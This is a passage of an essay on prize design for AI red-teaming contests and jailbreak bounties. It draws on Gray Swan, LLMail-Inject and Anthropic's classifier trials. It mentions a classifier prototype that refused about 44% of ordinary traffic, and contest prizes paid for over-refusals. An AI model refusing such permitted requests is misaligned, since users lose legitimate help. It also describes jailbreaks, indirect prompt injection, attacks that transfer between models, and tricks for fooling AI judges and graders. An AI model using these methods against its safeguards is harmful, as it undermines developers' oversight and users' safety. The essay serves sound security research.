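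One prize may still be a poor choice for the sponsor, because it also leads to larger payouts. In one of the paper's examples, two people can search, and anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw. Converted to dollars, their search costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000, and finding the flaw is worth $20,000 to the sponsor.

| Prizes | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Expected payout | Sponsor's expected gain |
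|---|---|---|---|
| One of $10,000 | 89% | $8,889 | $8,889 |
| $7,500 and $2,500 | 84% | $7,200 | $9,600 |
| One of $8,571 | 84% | $7,200 | $9,600 |

The split lowers the chance of success by five percentage points but saves money, because the sponsor pays the second prize only if both people find the flaw. The last row shows that a smaller single prize gives exactly the same results, so these effects have little to do with splitting. Gersbach and colleagues prove more generally that a sponsor who can choose the size of the prize never needs more than one. If a sponsor has a fixed budget and would lose any unspent money, as often happens in large institutions, it has no reason to value the saving and should offer the single $10,000 prize.

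This argument applies when there is only one flaw to find, because the second prize then pays for a duplicate report. If the runner-up has found a different flaw, the sponsor learns about a second flaw in return for the second prize.

### A star and nine ordinary entrants

Many contests have one entrant who is much better than the rest. Suppose each entrant has a weight, and their chance of winning equals their share of the total weight, as in a Tullock contest. The best entrant has a weight of 9, and each of nine ordinary entrants has a weight of 1. Entering costs an ordinary entrant $600.

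With a single $10,000 prize and k ordinary entrants, each of them expects to win

$10,000 / (9 + k).

With seven ordinary entrants this is $625, and with eight it is $588, so only seven enter.

Now suppose the sponsor pays $6,000 for first place and $4,000 for second. After someone wins first prize, the others compete for second in proportion to their weights. If all nine ordinary people enter, each has a 1 in 18 chance of coming first. Each comes second behind the star with a probability of 1/2 × 1/9, and second behind another ordinary entrant with a probability of 8/18 × 1/17. Together, these give an 8.2% chance of second place. Each ordinary entrant therefore expects

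$6,000 × 0.056 + $4,000 × 0.082 ≈ $660,

and all nine enter.

| | One $10,000 prize | $6,000 and $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people who enter | 7 | 9 |
| Expected winnings of each | $625 | $660 |
| Expected winnings of the star | $5,625 | $4,059 |
| Star's gain from 10% more winning weight | $233 | $138 |
| Ordinary entrant's gain from 10% more winning weight | $58 | $59 |

The star's expected winnings fall by $1,566, or 28%. About $1,200 of that comes from splitting the prize and the rest from the two additional rivals. The star's incentive to work harder also weakens by about 40%, while an ordinary entrant's hardly changes. Moldovanu and Sela found the same pattern, in which a second prize weakens the incentives of the most able person.

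How much this matters depends on whether the star still enters. A star consultant who could earn $5,000 elsewhere in the same time would enter the first contest but skip the second. Suppose the star has a 40% chance of finding a model's worst flaw and each ordinary entrant has a 2% chance. The chance that someone finds it is 48% with the star and seven ordinary entrants, and 50% with the star and nine. With nine ordinary entrants and no star, it is only 17%. A sponsor who wants to find the worst flaw should not risk losing the star to gain two more ordinary entrants.

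A much smaller second prize, about $1,700, would have been enough to attract all nine ordinary people, and the star would then expect $4,600. If the sponsor can add $800, a single prize of $10,800 also attracts all nine, and the star expects $5,400. Before splitting a prize to attract more people, a sponsor should check how much it would cost to raise it instead.

### Competing for the same entrants

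A sponsor may also have to compete with other contests for entrants. Azmat and Möller (2009), in *Competition among contests*, studied how such contests should divide their prizes. They concluded that organisers who want as many participants as possible should offer several prizes, but only when results depend strongly enough on effort.

In such contests, rivals use up most of the prize's value in competing for it. A flatter split makes the competition less intense, so entrants can expect to keep more of what they win. If results depend mostly on luck, entrants have little reason to try hard, and even a single prize leaves them a good expected profit. An earlier version of the paper, Azmat and Möller's *Competition amongst Contests*, reports that the winner's share of the money in professional road running tends to be larger where results are more random, which fits this prediction.

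Organisers who want the most total effort should offer a single prize, even when they compete with each other for entrants. Deng and colleagues (2025) extended this result to a much wider range of contests, including those with prize budgets of different sizes.

This is surprising, since a demanding contest seems likely to drive people to its rivals. It happens because entrants' combined effort is worth the prize minus their combined profit. Suppose two contests each offer $10,000, and people move between them until an entrant expects a profit of about $500 in either. If the less demanding contest attracts ten people, they keep $5,000 in total, and the sponsor gets effort worth $5,000. If the demanding one attracts four, they keep $2,000, and the sponsor gets effort worth $8,000.

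For a sponsor who wants coverage, the ten people may well be worth more than the extra $3,000 of effort. The analysis also assumes that everyone enters a contest, but a red-teamer who finds them all too demanding can choose not to enter any.

The best number of prizes changes again if the sponsor wants the best single entry. Deng and colleagues describe work by Stouras and others on competing contests with this aim. Several prizes are best when quality depends strongly on effort, because attracting people then matters more than making each one work harder, but a single prize is best when quality depends only weakly on effort. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that a search for the worst flaw always calls for a single prize.

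When contests run in parallel and each organizer wants as many participants as possible above some minimum skill level, the best structure is again equal prizes for the top few. A sponsor has a similar aim in a qualifying round, where everyone who meets the standard is useful and their ranking matters little.

### People who dislike risk

All these calculations value a 1 in 16 chance of $10,000 at $625. Many people would accept much less than $625 in cash instead of the gamble, especially if they have to spend $600 to enter.

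Suppose each ordinary entrant in the star example has $20,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, meaning that equal percentage changes in that sum matter equally to them. A single $10,000 prize then attracts four of them instead of seven, while a split into $6,000 and $4,000 attracts eight. Splitting the prize doubles the number of ordinary entrants here, whereas it added two when entrants didn't mind risk.

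*Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests* (Liu and Treich, 2021) studies how attitudes to risk affect the case for a single prize. One alternative it considers is a small guaranteed prize for the losers. In the star example, paying $200 to each loser and $8,400 to the winner also attracts eight ordinary entrants who dislike risk. The star expects about $4,540, compared with about $4,240 if the same eight compete for prizes of $6,000 and $4,000. Small payments to many people can therefore reassure beginners at less expense to the star than a large second prize. The sponsor would have to limit these payments to people who make a serious attempt, or it would pay for thousands of empty entries.

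Risk aversion also affects how hard people work after they enter. Deng and colleagues cite a result by Glazer and Hassin that the best contest for risk-averse entrants gives equal prizes to everyone except the worst performer. Moldovanu and Sela did not solve this case, but they expected several prizes to be best if entrants are sufficiently risk-averse. Sarne and Lepioshkin report a finding by Archak and Sundararajan that a sponsor facing such entrants may even want to offer more prizes than the number of submissions it can use.

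A single prize also changes who enters. In *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting* (2011), Dohmen and Falk let people in a laboratory experiment choose between fixed pay and pay that depended on results, including tournament pay. People who were more productive or more willing to take risks tended to choose pay for results. A sponsor who offers one large prize should therefore expect more risk-takers among its entrants. That may be an advantage in a search for a rare flaw, where the most useful people are often those willing to spend a week on an idea that will probably fail. It is a drawback for coverage, because cautious people may know languages or professions that the risk-takers don't.

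### What experiments have found

The experiments measured different things, and their results seem to depend on what was measured. In *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) compared a winner-take-all contest with a proportional prize of the same size, and let people decide whether to enter.

The proportional prize attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement because differences in ability discouraged weaker people less. The stronger entrants performed as well as before.

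The Tullock formula doesn't predict this result, because it gives the same answer for both kinds of prize. In a contest that the best performer wins outright, a weak entrant's chance of winning is much smaller than their share of the total achievement. If entrants dislike risk, the gap would be wider still. A red-teaming tournament ranked by total breaks is probably closer to the experiment than to the Tullock formula, because an entrant who typically scores 300 breaks will almost always beat one who typically scores 30.

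*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) provides evidence in favour of a single prize. The study ran an innovation contest with a large life sciences company. Some participants competed for a single prize, and others for the same total amount shared among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, and the difference was much larger for teams than for individuals.

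These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different outcomes. Cason and colleagues measured entry and total achievement, and sharing the money increased both. Graff Zivin and Lyons measured novelty, for which a few unusual ideas can matter more than many ordinary ones. Both patterns fit the theory fairly well, but neither experiment tested red-teaming, and their tasks differ from it in important ways. A red-teamer may need days of failed attempts before achieving anything, so even a proportional prize would give many beginners nothing.

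Evidence from real contests for advertising ideas favours offering more prizes. Theory gives conflicting predictions about prize structure, so Kireyev (2020), in *Markets for ideas*, fitted a model of entry to data from a platform that major advertisers use, then simulated contests with other designs. INSEAD Knowledge, describing what such a model implies for organisers, recommends setting the number of prizes at 20% to 30% of the expected number of entries. Moving from two prizes to three or four makes little difference because it hardly changes a potential entrant's odds of winning.

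In a contest with 464 entrants who each submit one entry, that advice means between 93 and 139 prizes. It assumes that nobody can win more than one, a sensible rule for a sponsor who wants variety. According to the article, limiting how many entries each person can submit encourages timid people but lowers the quality of submissions. Red-teaming sponsors should be wary of such limits, since most attackers need repeated attempts to find anything.

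The advice applies less well to hard targets. Many people can come up with a usable advertising idea in an afternoon, and judges can rank almost any set of ideas. But if only five people break a model, a contest with 100 prizes will either leave most of the prizes unclaimed or pay people who found nothing.

### Choosing for the worst flaw or for coverage

For a sponsor who wants to find a model's worst flaw, the evidence points towards a single prize, or a first prize much larger than the rest. This keeps the strongest people interested and gives them a reason to continue once they are ahead. The theoretical case is fairly strong when the sponsor can count on the right people to enter, but weaker when several contests compete for them or when they would prefer paid work to a gamble. In those cases a modest second prize is a good way to reduce the risk that they stay away, and the star example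 suggests that less than a fifth of the budget may be enough.

The sponsor should also make sure first place goes to the most serious flaw. If the contest ranks people by number of breaks, a single large prize will encourage the leading attackers to collect easy breaks as fast as they can.

A sponsor who wants to find many kinds of flaw has more reason to offer several prizes. They attract more entrants, including people who dislike risk, and give weaker entrants a realistic chance of winning something. Laboratory evidence suggests that they increase entry and total achievement, but more entrants don't necessarily find more kinds of flaw. If the ten highest scorers all used the same trick, the sponsor would award prizes for second to tenth place without learning of another kind of flaw.

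A sponsor would probably do better to offer a separate first prize for each area it wants tested, such as a language, a type of harm or a type of tool. A $10,000 budget could pay for ten such prizes of $1,000, with a limit of one or two per person. The limit keeps the strongest entrant from winning them all, so an ordinary entrant who speaks Khmer or understands medical billing has a realistic chance of winning at least one. Each prize also pays for testing in a different area. But $1,000 may be too little to attract anyone to the hardest areas, so the prizes for those could be larger.

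No experiment seems to have compared prize splits in a red-teaming contest, although platforms that run regular rounds could do so cheaply. An organiser could keep the total prize money the same and randomly assign each target one prize or several. To judge the result, the organiser would need to record the severity of the worst flaw and the number of distinct flaws found on each target, as well as counting entrants and breaks, because those two measures are what the two kinds of sponsor are paying for.

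## What each successful attack earns

A sponsor that splits a prize by rank must still decide what the ranking should count. Most AI contests count successful attacks, and some also pay for each one directly, so the sponsor has to decide whether every attack is worth the same. The contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025 illustrates these choices because it paid entrants in five ways.

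### The five parts of a $171,800 pool

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the prizes for a contest in which entrants attacked 22 AI models whose names they couldn't see. Entrants tried to make the models produce 44 forbidden behaviours, which Gray Swan released in four waves.

| Part of the pool | Amount | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings by number of breaks | $86,000 | Top 40 in each of the first two waves, top 60 in the third, top 100 overall |
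| Shared pools | $45,000 | Everyone with a counted break, in proportion to their breaks |
| First full breaks | $25,800 | First person to break a model on every behaviour in a wave ($300 each time) |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | The 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused ($500 each) |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | First 50 new users to score a break ($100 each) |

The rankings rewarded breadth. Each entrant could score only once for a given behaviour on a given model, so repeating a success earned nothing, but someone with a method that worked on many models could score on each. Speed broke ties. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the top five all finished with exactly 924 breaks. At most 968 breaks were possible, and two models joined late, so these five had probably broken everything they could. Speed alone decided who got $2,000 and who got $1,000. A sponsor gains little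 from learning of a break a few hours sooner, and the tie-break favoured people who were free when a wave opened on a Saturday.

The shared pools reward volume. Gray Swan divided $15,000 among all breaks in the first two waves, and another $15,000 among those in each of the last two. In its example, 3,000 breaks would earn $5 each. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted. If that limit applied to each pool, each counted break earned at least $1 and later ones earned nothing. The obvious way to exploit this is to collect easy breaks before the limit is reached and skip the hard ones.

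The $300 awards rewarded entrants for persisting with a single model, including on behaviours that someone chasing the rankings could skip. In a wave with nine behaviours, breaking eight earned nothing from this part of the pool. But the award was the same for the weakest model as for the strongest. An accepted appeal kept its original submission time, so an entrant could submit a doubtful break early and argue for it later.

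Paying for over-refusals is useful because a developer could otherwise score well by making its model refuse almost everything. The rules required each person's reports to differ meaningfully from one another but not from other people's, so the sponsors could end up paying 20 people for much the same list. Equal prizes also gave someone safely in the top 20 no reason to look for more.

Awards for newcomers bring in beginners, but they also give experienced entrants a reason to open a second account and score one easy break. Gray Swan excluded anyone who had scored in an earlier contest, but this rule works only if Gray Swan can recognise those people when they use new accounts.

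The smaller parts of the prize pool had a large effect on what people earned. The people in first, fourth and fifth place overall each had 924 breaks. The winner received $7,332, the person in fourth received $9,262, the most of anyone in the top ten, and the person in fifth received $3,659. The overall ranking accounts for only $250 of the gap between fourth and fifth, so the rest must have come mainly from the wave rankings, the $300 awards and the over-refusals. Paying in several ways gives different people something to aim for, but makes it hard to tell afterwards which prize produced which effort.

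### What the averages hide

Dziemian and colleagues analysed the second contest with detailed records, which was on indirect prompt injection. It ran for three weeks in late 2025, with a $40,000 prize pool. The table compares both contests with LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft ran with academic partners from December 2024 to February 2025. Entrants in LLMail-Inject tried to make an AI email assistant send a message its user had not asked for. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts of participants, attempts and breaks for that contest.

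| Contest | Prize money | Per participant | Per break | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | $171,800 | $86 | $2.77 | 9.5 cents |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 | $86 | $4.63 | 14.7 cents |
| LLMail-Inject | $10,000 | $16 | $3.31 | 2.7 cents |

The match between the two $86 figures is almost certainly a coincidence. Gray Swan paid $40,000 to 631 participants in its first contest in 2024, or about $63 each, so there is no sign of a standard rate. The per-attempt figures are only roughly comparable, because the late-2025 count excludes repeats of the same text and the LLMail-Inject count includes them.

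In spring 2025, prizes averaged $86 per entrant, but more than 90% of entrants received nothing. The 161 people who were paid received an average of $1,067. The top ten took about $53,700 between them, or 31% of the pool.

Work was just as concentrated. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active people in the late-2025 contest, about a ninth of the field, made roughly 88% of both the attempts and the breaks. Those 50 averaged about 150 breaks each, while the other 414 averaged between two and three. If the prize money had been divided in proportion to breaks, the top 50 would have earned an average of about $700 each and the others about $12.

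The same 50 people made nearly 4,800 attempts each, so even $700 is not much for the work. If each attempt took one minute, they earned less than $9 an hour. Few professionals would do this for the money, which suggests that enjoyment, reputation or the hope of a job kept the most active people going.

The number of entrants is therefore a poor guide to what a sponsor gets from a contest. The late-2025 contest would have lost about 500 breaks without 200 of its occasional entrants, and about 1,500 without ten of its 50 most active entrants. The occasional entrants may still matter for coverage.

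### Why a flat rate favours weak models

An entrant choosing a target cares about

expected pay per attempt = chance of a break × pay per break.

In the late-2025 contest, 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. If every successful attack had paid the average of $4.63, an attempt would have been worth 39 cents on Gemini and about 2 cents on Claude, so someone interested only in money would have chosen Gemini over Claude.

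Attack success rates can differ as much between tasks as between models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the spring contest, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

Actual behaviour was less extreme. In spring 2025 the most robust model needed about 68 attempts per break and the weakest about 15, yet the most robust received 110,000 attempts and the weakest 76,000. Much of this is probably because entrants could score only once per behaviour and model, so after breaking an easy model on every behaviour, they had only harder models left to score on. In the late-2025 contest, the weakest model received more attempts than the most robust, but the gap was much smaller than the difference in expected pay.

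A second reason to attack strong models is that attacks that break them often work on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The spring contest showed the same one-way pattern. Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of that contest's attacks carried over to other models.

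An attacker who breaks the strongest model can expect to break seven or eight of the other twelve with little more work. Under a flat rate, that makes the first break worth about eight times its posted price. A flat rate still favours easy targets, because this gain offsets only about half of the seventeenfold difference in success rates, and attacks on weak models also carry over to other weak models.

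### The case for paying by difficulty

To make all targets equally attractive, the sponsor can set

pay per break = k / success rate,

where k is what the sponsor is willing to pay for one attempt. The late-2025 contest paid 14.7 cents per attempt. With k at that level, a break of Claude Opus 4.5 would earn about $29 and a break of Gemini 2.5 Pro about $1.73. If entrants had made the same attempts as before, the total would still have been $40,000.

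This formula balances the attackers' incentives, but it doesn't show that a hard break is worth 17 times as much to the sponsor. The ratio is much smaller if an attack's value is the number of models it works on. A break of the strongest model works on eight or nine models. If a break of a weak model works on four or five in total, the hard break is only about twice as valuable.

Scarcity is a better argument for paying more for breaks of robust models. The contest produced around 1,700 breaks of Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 60 of Claude Opus 4.5, which was broken in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Another Gemini break would probably have taught its developer very little, while a Claude break in one of the remaining 24 scenarios would have been new. Claude's developer also couldn't have learned much from breaks of weaker models, since so few of those attacks worked on more robust ones. A sponsor has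 good reason to pay several times the normal rate for breaks of its model if that model is the most robust in the contest, but not if it is weak.

LLMail-Inject priced difficulty with a formula. Each of its 40 levels combined a scenario, a defence and a model. A team that solved a level received

points = order factor × 0.85ˢ,

where s is the number of teams that solved it. The order factor was 1 for the first team and fell by 5% for each later one, to a minimum of 0.75.

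| Teams that solved the level | Points for the first team | Points for the last team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A level that only one team solved was worth as much as about 22 levels each solved by 20 teams. Solving a level first earned at most a third more than solving it late. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the 0.75 minimum so that teams would still attempt levels that many others had solved, but the difficulty factor works against this because a team that solves a popular level late earns almost nothing.

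A very useful property of the formula is that contestants lower the value of the levels they have solved if they open a second team and solve them again, or if they give the solutions to a friend.

### How difficulty prices go wrong

Under the LLMail-Inject formula, an entrant can't know what a break will be worth, because each later solution cuts its value by 15%. Fixing prices in advance from an earlier round avoids this uncertainty, but the prices may be badly out of date. If the price is $29 and someone finds a method that breaks the strongest model in every scenario, the sponsor could owe $29 hundreds of times. Capping the number of payments for each target would limit the cost.

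A target can also look hard because few teams try it or because it barely works. LLMail-Inject counted the teams that solved a level but not the teams that tried, so a dull level that few teams tried paid as well as a difficult one. Almost no attack on one of the contest's two models got past a particular defence once the model had to read more than two emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't handle the way the defence formatted the text. A sponsor has no reason to pay extra for breaking an assistant that is hard to attack only because it can't read its emails.

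For their own analysis, Abdelnabi and colleagues used the team success rate, the share of teams attempting a level that solved it. On the last group of levels with GPT-4o-mini, it ranged from 60% for the weakest defence to 17% for all the defences combined. This is a fairer measure of difficulty, but basing prizes on it would be dangerous because a team could register fake teams that try a level and fail, raising the prize for its own solution. Prizes based on the success rate per attempt have the same problem, since an attacker with a working method could first submit a few hundred useless messages.

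Paying more for hard targets also increases the reward for luck. AI models respond differently to the same text at different times, so an attack that nearly always fails may succeed if someone sends it often enough. LLMail-Inject did not penalise repeated submissions, partly because one of its models was so inconsistent. If a successful attack pays $29 and works once in 200 tries, repeating it is worthwhile for anyone who can do so quickly. The simplest protection is to require an attack to succeed several times in a row.

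Finally, difficulty pricing moves money away from beginners. With a fixed budget, paying $29 for the hardest breaks means paying under $2 for the easiest, which are the only ones most beginners manage. A sensible compromise would be a few broad price bands, for example one, three or ten times a basic rate, which the sponsor could assign based on results from the previous round. Bands are cruder than the formula, but entrants can understand them, and small errors in measuring difficulty won't change the price.

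### Ranks, takeovers and judged prizes

LLMail-Inject used points only to rank teams. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2024) lists the prizes as $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. A 2025 contest with more than 500 participants had much more top-heavy prizes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that it paid seven places, from $8,000 for first and $3,500 for second down to $250.

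| Ranking | First prize | Share of the ranking money | Gap to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 (overall ranking) | $2,000 | 4% | $250 |
| LLMail-Inject | $4,000 | 40% | $1,000 |
| Nasr and colleagues | $8,000 | 55% | $4,500 |

Under Gray Swan's ranking, contestants have the most incentive to reach the top 100 and little incentive to finish first. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the first prize was large enough to compete for, but fifth place paid only $50 more than sixth.

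As in the spring 2025 contest, the best entrants in LLMail-Inject solved nearly every level, and speed seems to have helped separate them. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* reports that the first two teams solved 36 levels each and the next two solved 35. The winner, who worked alone, was often among the first to solve a level. Harder levels would have separated the top teams better. Team prizes can also leave individuals with less money for a higher place. An equal split would have given each of the five members of the second-placed team $600, while the one person in fourth place received $1,000.

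Microsoft could extend the contest if at least a tenth of the levels had each been solved by three teams or fewer. The contest ended on 3 February, two weeks after the announced date. An extension brings more work on hard levels without raising the prizes, but it is unwelcome to a leading team that has planned its time around the original deadline.

Nasr and colleagues also describe a $200 takeover prize for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. As in HackAPrompt 2.0, anyone who found a shorter one took the prize from its holder. This gave people a reason to keep working on a challenge after they had broken it, which the main score barely did. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so cutting a 100-token prompt in half added 50 points, or about 1%, while breaking another challenge added nearly 5,000.

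Takeover prizes have two weaknesses. Holding the award early earns nothing, so a careful entrant keeps a short prompt secret until the last few minutes, when rivals have no time to respond. The prize also rewards short prompts, and a prompt's length may have little to do with how dangerous it is. Nasr and colleagues wanted entrants to keep refining their attacks and find innovative solutions, but an entrant can win by deleting a word. A sponsor could base the takeover on something it values more, such as the number of models an attack breaks.

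For a small event at the DEF CON convention, Gray Swan did not base prizes on the number of successful attacks. Its *DEF CON 33* offers four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impress a panel of judges. Entrants can't win by submitting more attacks, but they have to guess what the judges will find interesting.

### Duplicates, second accounts and shared breaks

The spring 2025 contest had 968 combinations of model and behaviour, and entrants scored about 62,000 breaks, an average of 64 per combination. The once-only rule applied to each person separately, so 64 people could all be paid for breaking the same model in the same way. Some repetition is useful because it shows a weakness is easy to find, but the sponsors presumably learned much more from the first few breaks of each combination than from the sixtieth.

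Duplicate attacks are difficult to detect. Dziemian and colleagues removed attacks with identical text against the same model and behaviour, but changing one word is enough to get around this filter. They acknowledge that some people made many attempts with a single strategy, which they kept because they saw no clear way to remove them.

LLMail-Inject's organisers tried a stricter approach in a follow-up contest with $6,000 in prizes. They blocked successful attacks from the first contest, along with close paraphrases. To set the cutoff for each old attack, they used software to generate many rewordings and measured how much these differed in meaning from the original. They then blocked any new entry that fell within that distance. This method catches a chosen share of the rewordings that the same software would produce, but it has no such guarantee against a person trying to evade it.

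Entrants to the follow-up made 90,916 submissions and succeeded 306 times. The success rate fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and each successful attack cost the sponsor about $20 in prizes, six times as much as before. Microsoft had also strengthened its other defences, so the block on old attacks explains only part of the change. Still, a sponsor that pays only for new ideas should expect far fewer successful attacks for its money.

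Limits on what each person can earn make second accounts more valuable. In the spring 2025 contest, someone with 924 breaks could have submitted them all again under another name and gained several hundred dollars from the shared pools and another spot in the rankings. Gray Swan banned multiple registrations and paid only people who had earned at least $100 in total, carrying smaller sums over to later contests. The minimum makes it pointless to open dozens of accounts with a few breaks each, but it also makes honest beginners wait for their money. The newcomer award was exactly $100, so one break was enough to reach the minimum.

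Sharing successful attacks is harder to prevent. Two friends who exchange attacks both move up the rankings, and when 100 places pay, neither is likely to push the other out of the prizes. They would be more cautious about sharing if there were only one prize. Gray Swan prohibited sharing during the contest, but similar entries don't prove that anyone broke the rule. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. Each of the first four families came from one person, while nine people contributed to the fifth. Those nine may have shared their attacks, or they may all have already known the same technique.

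### When the AI judge is wrong

Entrants in Gray Swan's spring contest could appeal the AI judge's rulings, but appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because entrants have no reason to contest a payment for a failed attack. The researchers later used a stricter AI judge to select attacks for a benchmark, which suggests they did not want to rely on the contest's rulings alone.

Mistaken approvals do the most damage on hard targets. If a judge wrongly accepts one in 500 failed attempts, about 2% of the accepted breaks are false on a model that really breaks 8.5% of the time, compared with 28% on a model that breaks 0.5% of the time. A contest that pays by difficulty would then pay the most for breaks where the rulings are least reliable.

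It would also encourage people to attack the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues warn that AI judges can be fooled, and quick feedback gives entrants many chances to learn what a judge will accept. Where a program can check the result, the sponsor should use one. In the late-2025 contest, only two of the 41 scenarios relied entirely on an AI judge. But programs also make mistakes, and Nasr and colleagues needed human judges to hear appeals against automatic rulings.

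Human review is practical if the sponsor reserves it for the breaks that earn the most. Reading all 62,000 breaks from the spring contest would have been a huge task, but one person could check the 60 or so against Claude Opus 4.5 in a few days.

### Comparing models after an uneven contest

Payment rules also affect the attack success rates that people use to compare models. Suppose experts break a model on 2% of attempts and beginners on 0.2%. If experts make half of the attempts, the measured rate is 1.1%. If a flat payment drives most experts to easier targets, so that experts make only a tenth of the attempts, the measured rate falls to 0.38%. The same model then looks almost three times as robust.

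The order in which people attack targets also matters. In LLMail-Inject, teams that beat one of the defences needed an average of 157 submissions before their first success on the first group of levels, but only 46 on the third, which the organisers had designed to be harder. The teams had reused what worked on the first group. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest late, when entrants already had good attacks, and the researchers note that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

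Fifty people were responsible for most of the activity in the contest, so the results depend heavily on what they chose to do. Dziemian and colleagues argue that uneven effort did not determine their results, and the models' ranking did stay largely stable during the contest.

The rerun of successful attacks is a useful check because every model that could run a scenario faced the same attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest in the contest, did slightly better than two other models. Attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. The rerun has its own bias, because the collection included 344 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini and only 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

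A sponsor who wants both discoveries and a fair comparison of models would do better to pay for them separately. The open contest could pay more for hard targets, which would make its success rates unsuitable for comparing models. A smaller group could make a fixed number of attempts on every model, in random order, for a flat fee regardless of success.

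## Bounties for a hard target and prizes for judged reports

Paying for each break works only if contestants can find breaks. A developer that thinks its safeguards are nearly unbreakable usually offers a bounty for a universal jailbreak instead. In the strictest form, the developer pays a fixed sum for one attack that gets the model to answer every question on a forbidden list, and nothing for an attack that gets answers to most of them.

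### What an hour of searching is worth

Someone deciding whether to try for such a bounty doesn't know whether a universal jailbreak exists. If p is the chance that one exists, s is the chance of finding it in h hours if it does, and R is the reward, then

expected reward per hour = R × p × s / h.

Suppose the reward is $25,000 and, if a jailbreak exists, 100 hours of work would give a 20% chance of finding it. Each hour is then worth $50 to someone certain that a jailbreak exists, $25 to someone who thinks the chance is 50%, and $5 to someone who thinks it is 10%.

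Each week without success also lowers the value of another hour's work, because it becomes less likely that there is anything to find. The table is for someone who starts with a 50% estimate that there is something to find and revises it after each 100 hours without success.

| Hours spent without success | Chance that a jailbreak exists | Value of another hour, $25,000 reward | Value of another hour, $50,000 reward |
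|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $25 | $50 |
| 100 | 44% | $22 | $44 |
| 300 | 34% | $17 | $34 |
| 500 | 25% | $12 | $25 |
| 700 | 17% | $9 | $17 |

A person whose time is worth $18 an hour gives up after 300 hours if the reward is $25,000 and after 700 hours if it is $50,000, so doubling the reward more than doubles the search. But someone who initially sees only a 10% chance of success never begins, because even the larger reward is worth an expected $10 an hour. Rivals lower the expected reward further if the sponsor pays only the first person to succeed.

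The length of the list also matters. If an attack has an independent 70% chance of working on each question, it works on all ten questions 3% of the time and on all five questions of a shorter list 17% of the time. In practice, the results are less independent because a method that works on one question often works on the next, so the hardest question may matter more than the number of questions.

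### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published the most detailed records of such bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 trial of classifiers, AI models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. It asked them for a single jailbreak that would get the chatbot to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

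About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions, so an all-or-nothing bounty would have paid nothing. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour of work, because the reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report.

Partial payment kept people working, but it also made the automated grading an easier target than the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited it, earning points for answers that would have been much less useful to a real attacker. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

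In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, gives the results. Anthropic offered no prize money until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. Four of them cleared all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

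Anthropic paid these four $55,000, about $15 per hour worked by all participants combined. The two who had missed the advertised prizes shared $25,000 of it. Nobody knew about this extra money during the contest, so it can't have affected how hard anyone worked that week, but it may have made people more willing to enter the next one.

The prizes alone can't explain why participants broke the second system but not the first. The 2024 prototype refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, which made it very hard to break but also impractical to sell. Participants in the demonstration also got quick automated feedback, whereas those in the earlier trial could resubmit each report only once.

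Anthropic later tested four more systems, with top payments between $25,000 and $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as a serious break if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks found through the bounty |
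|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

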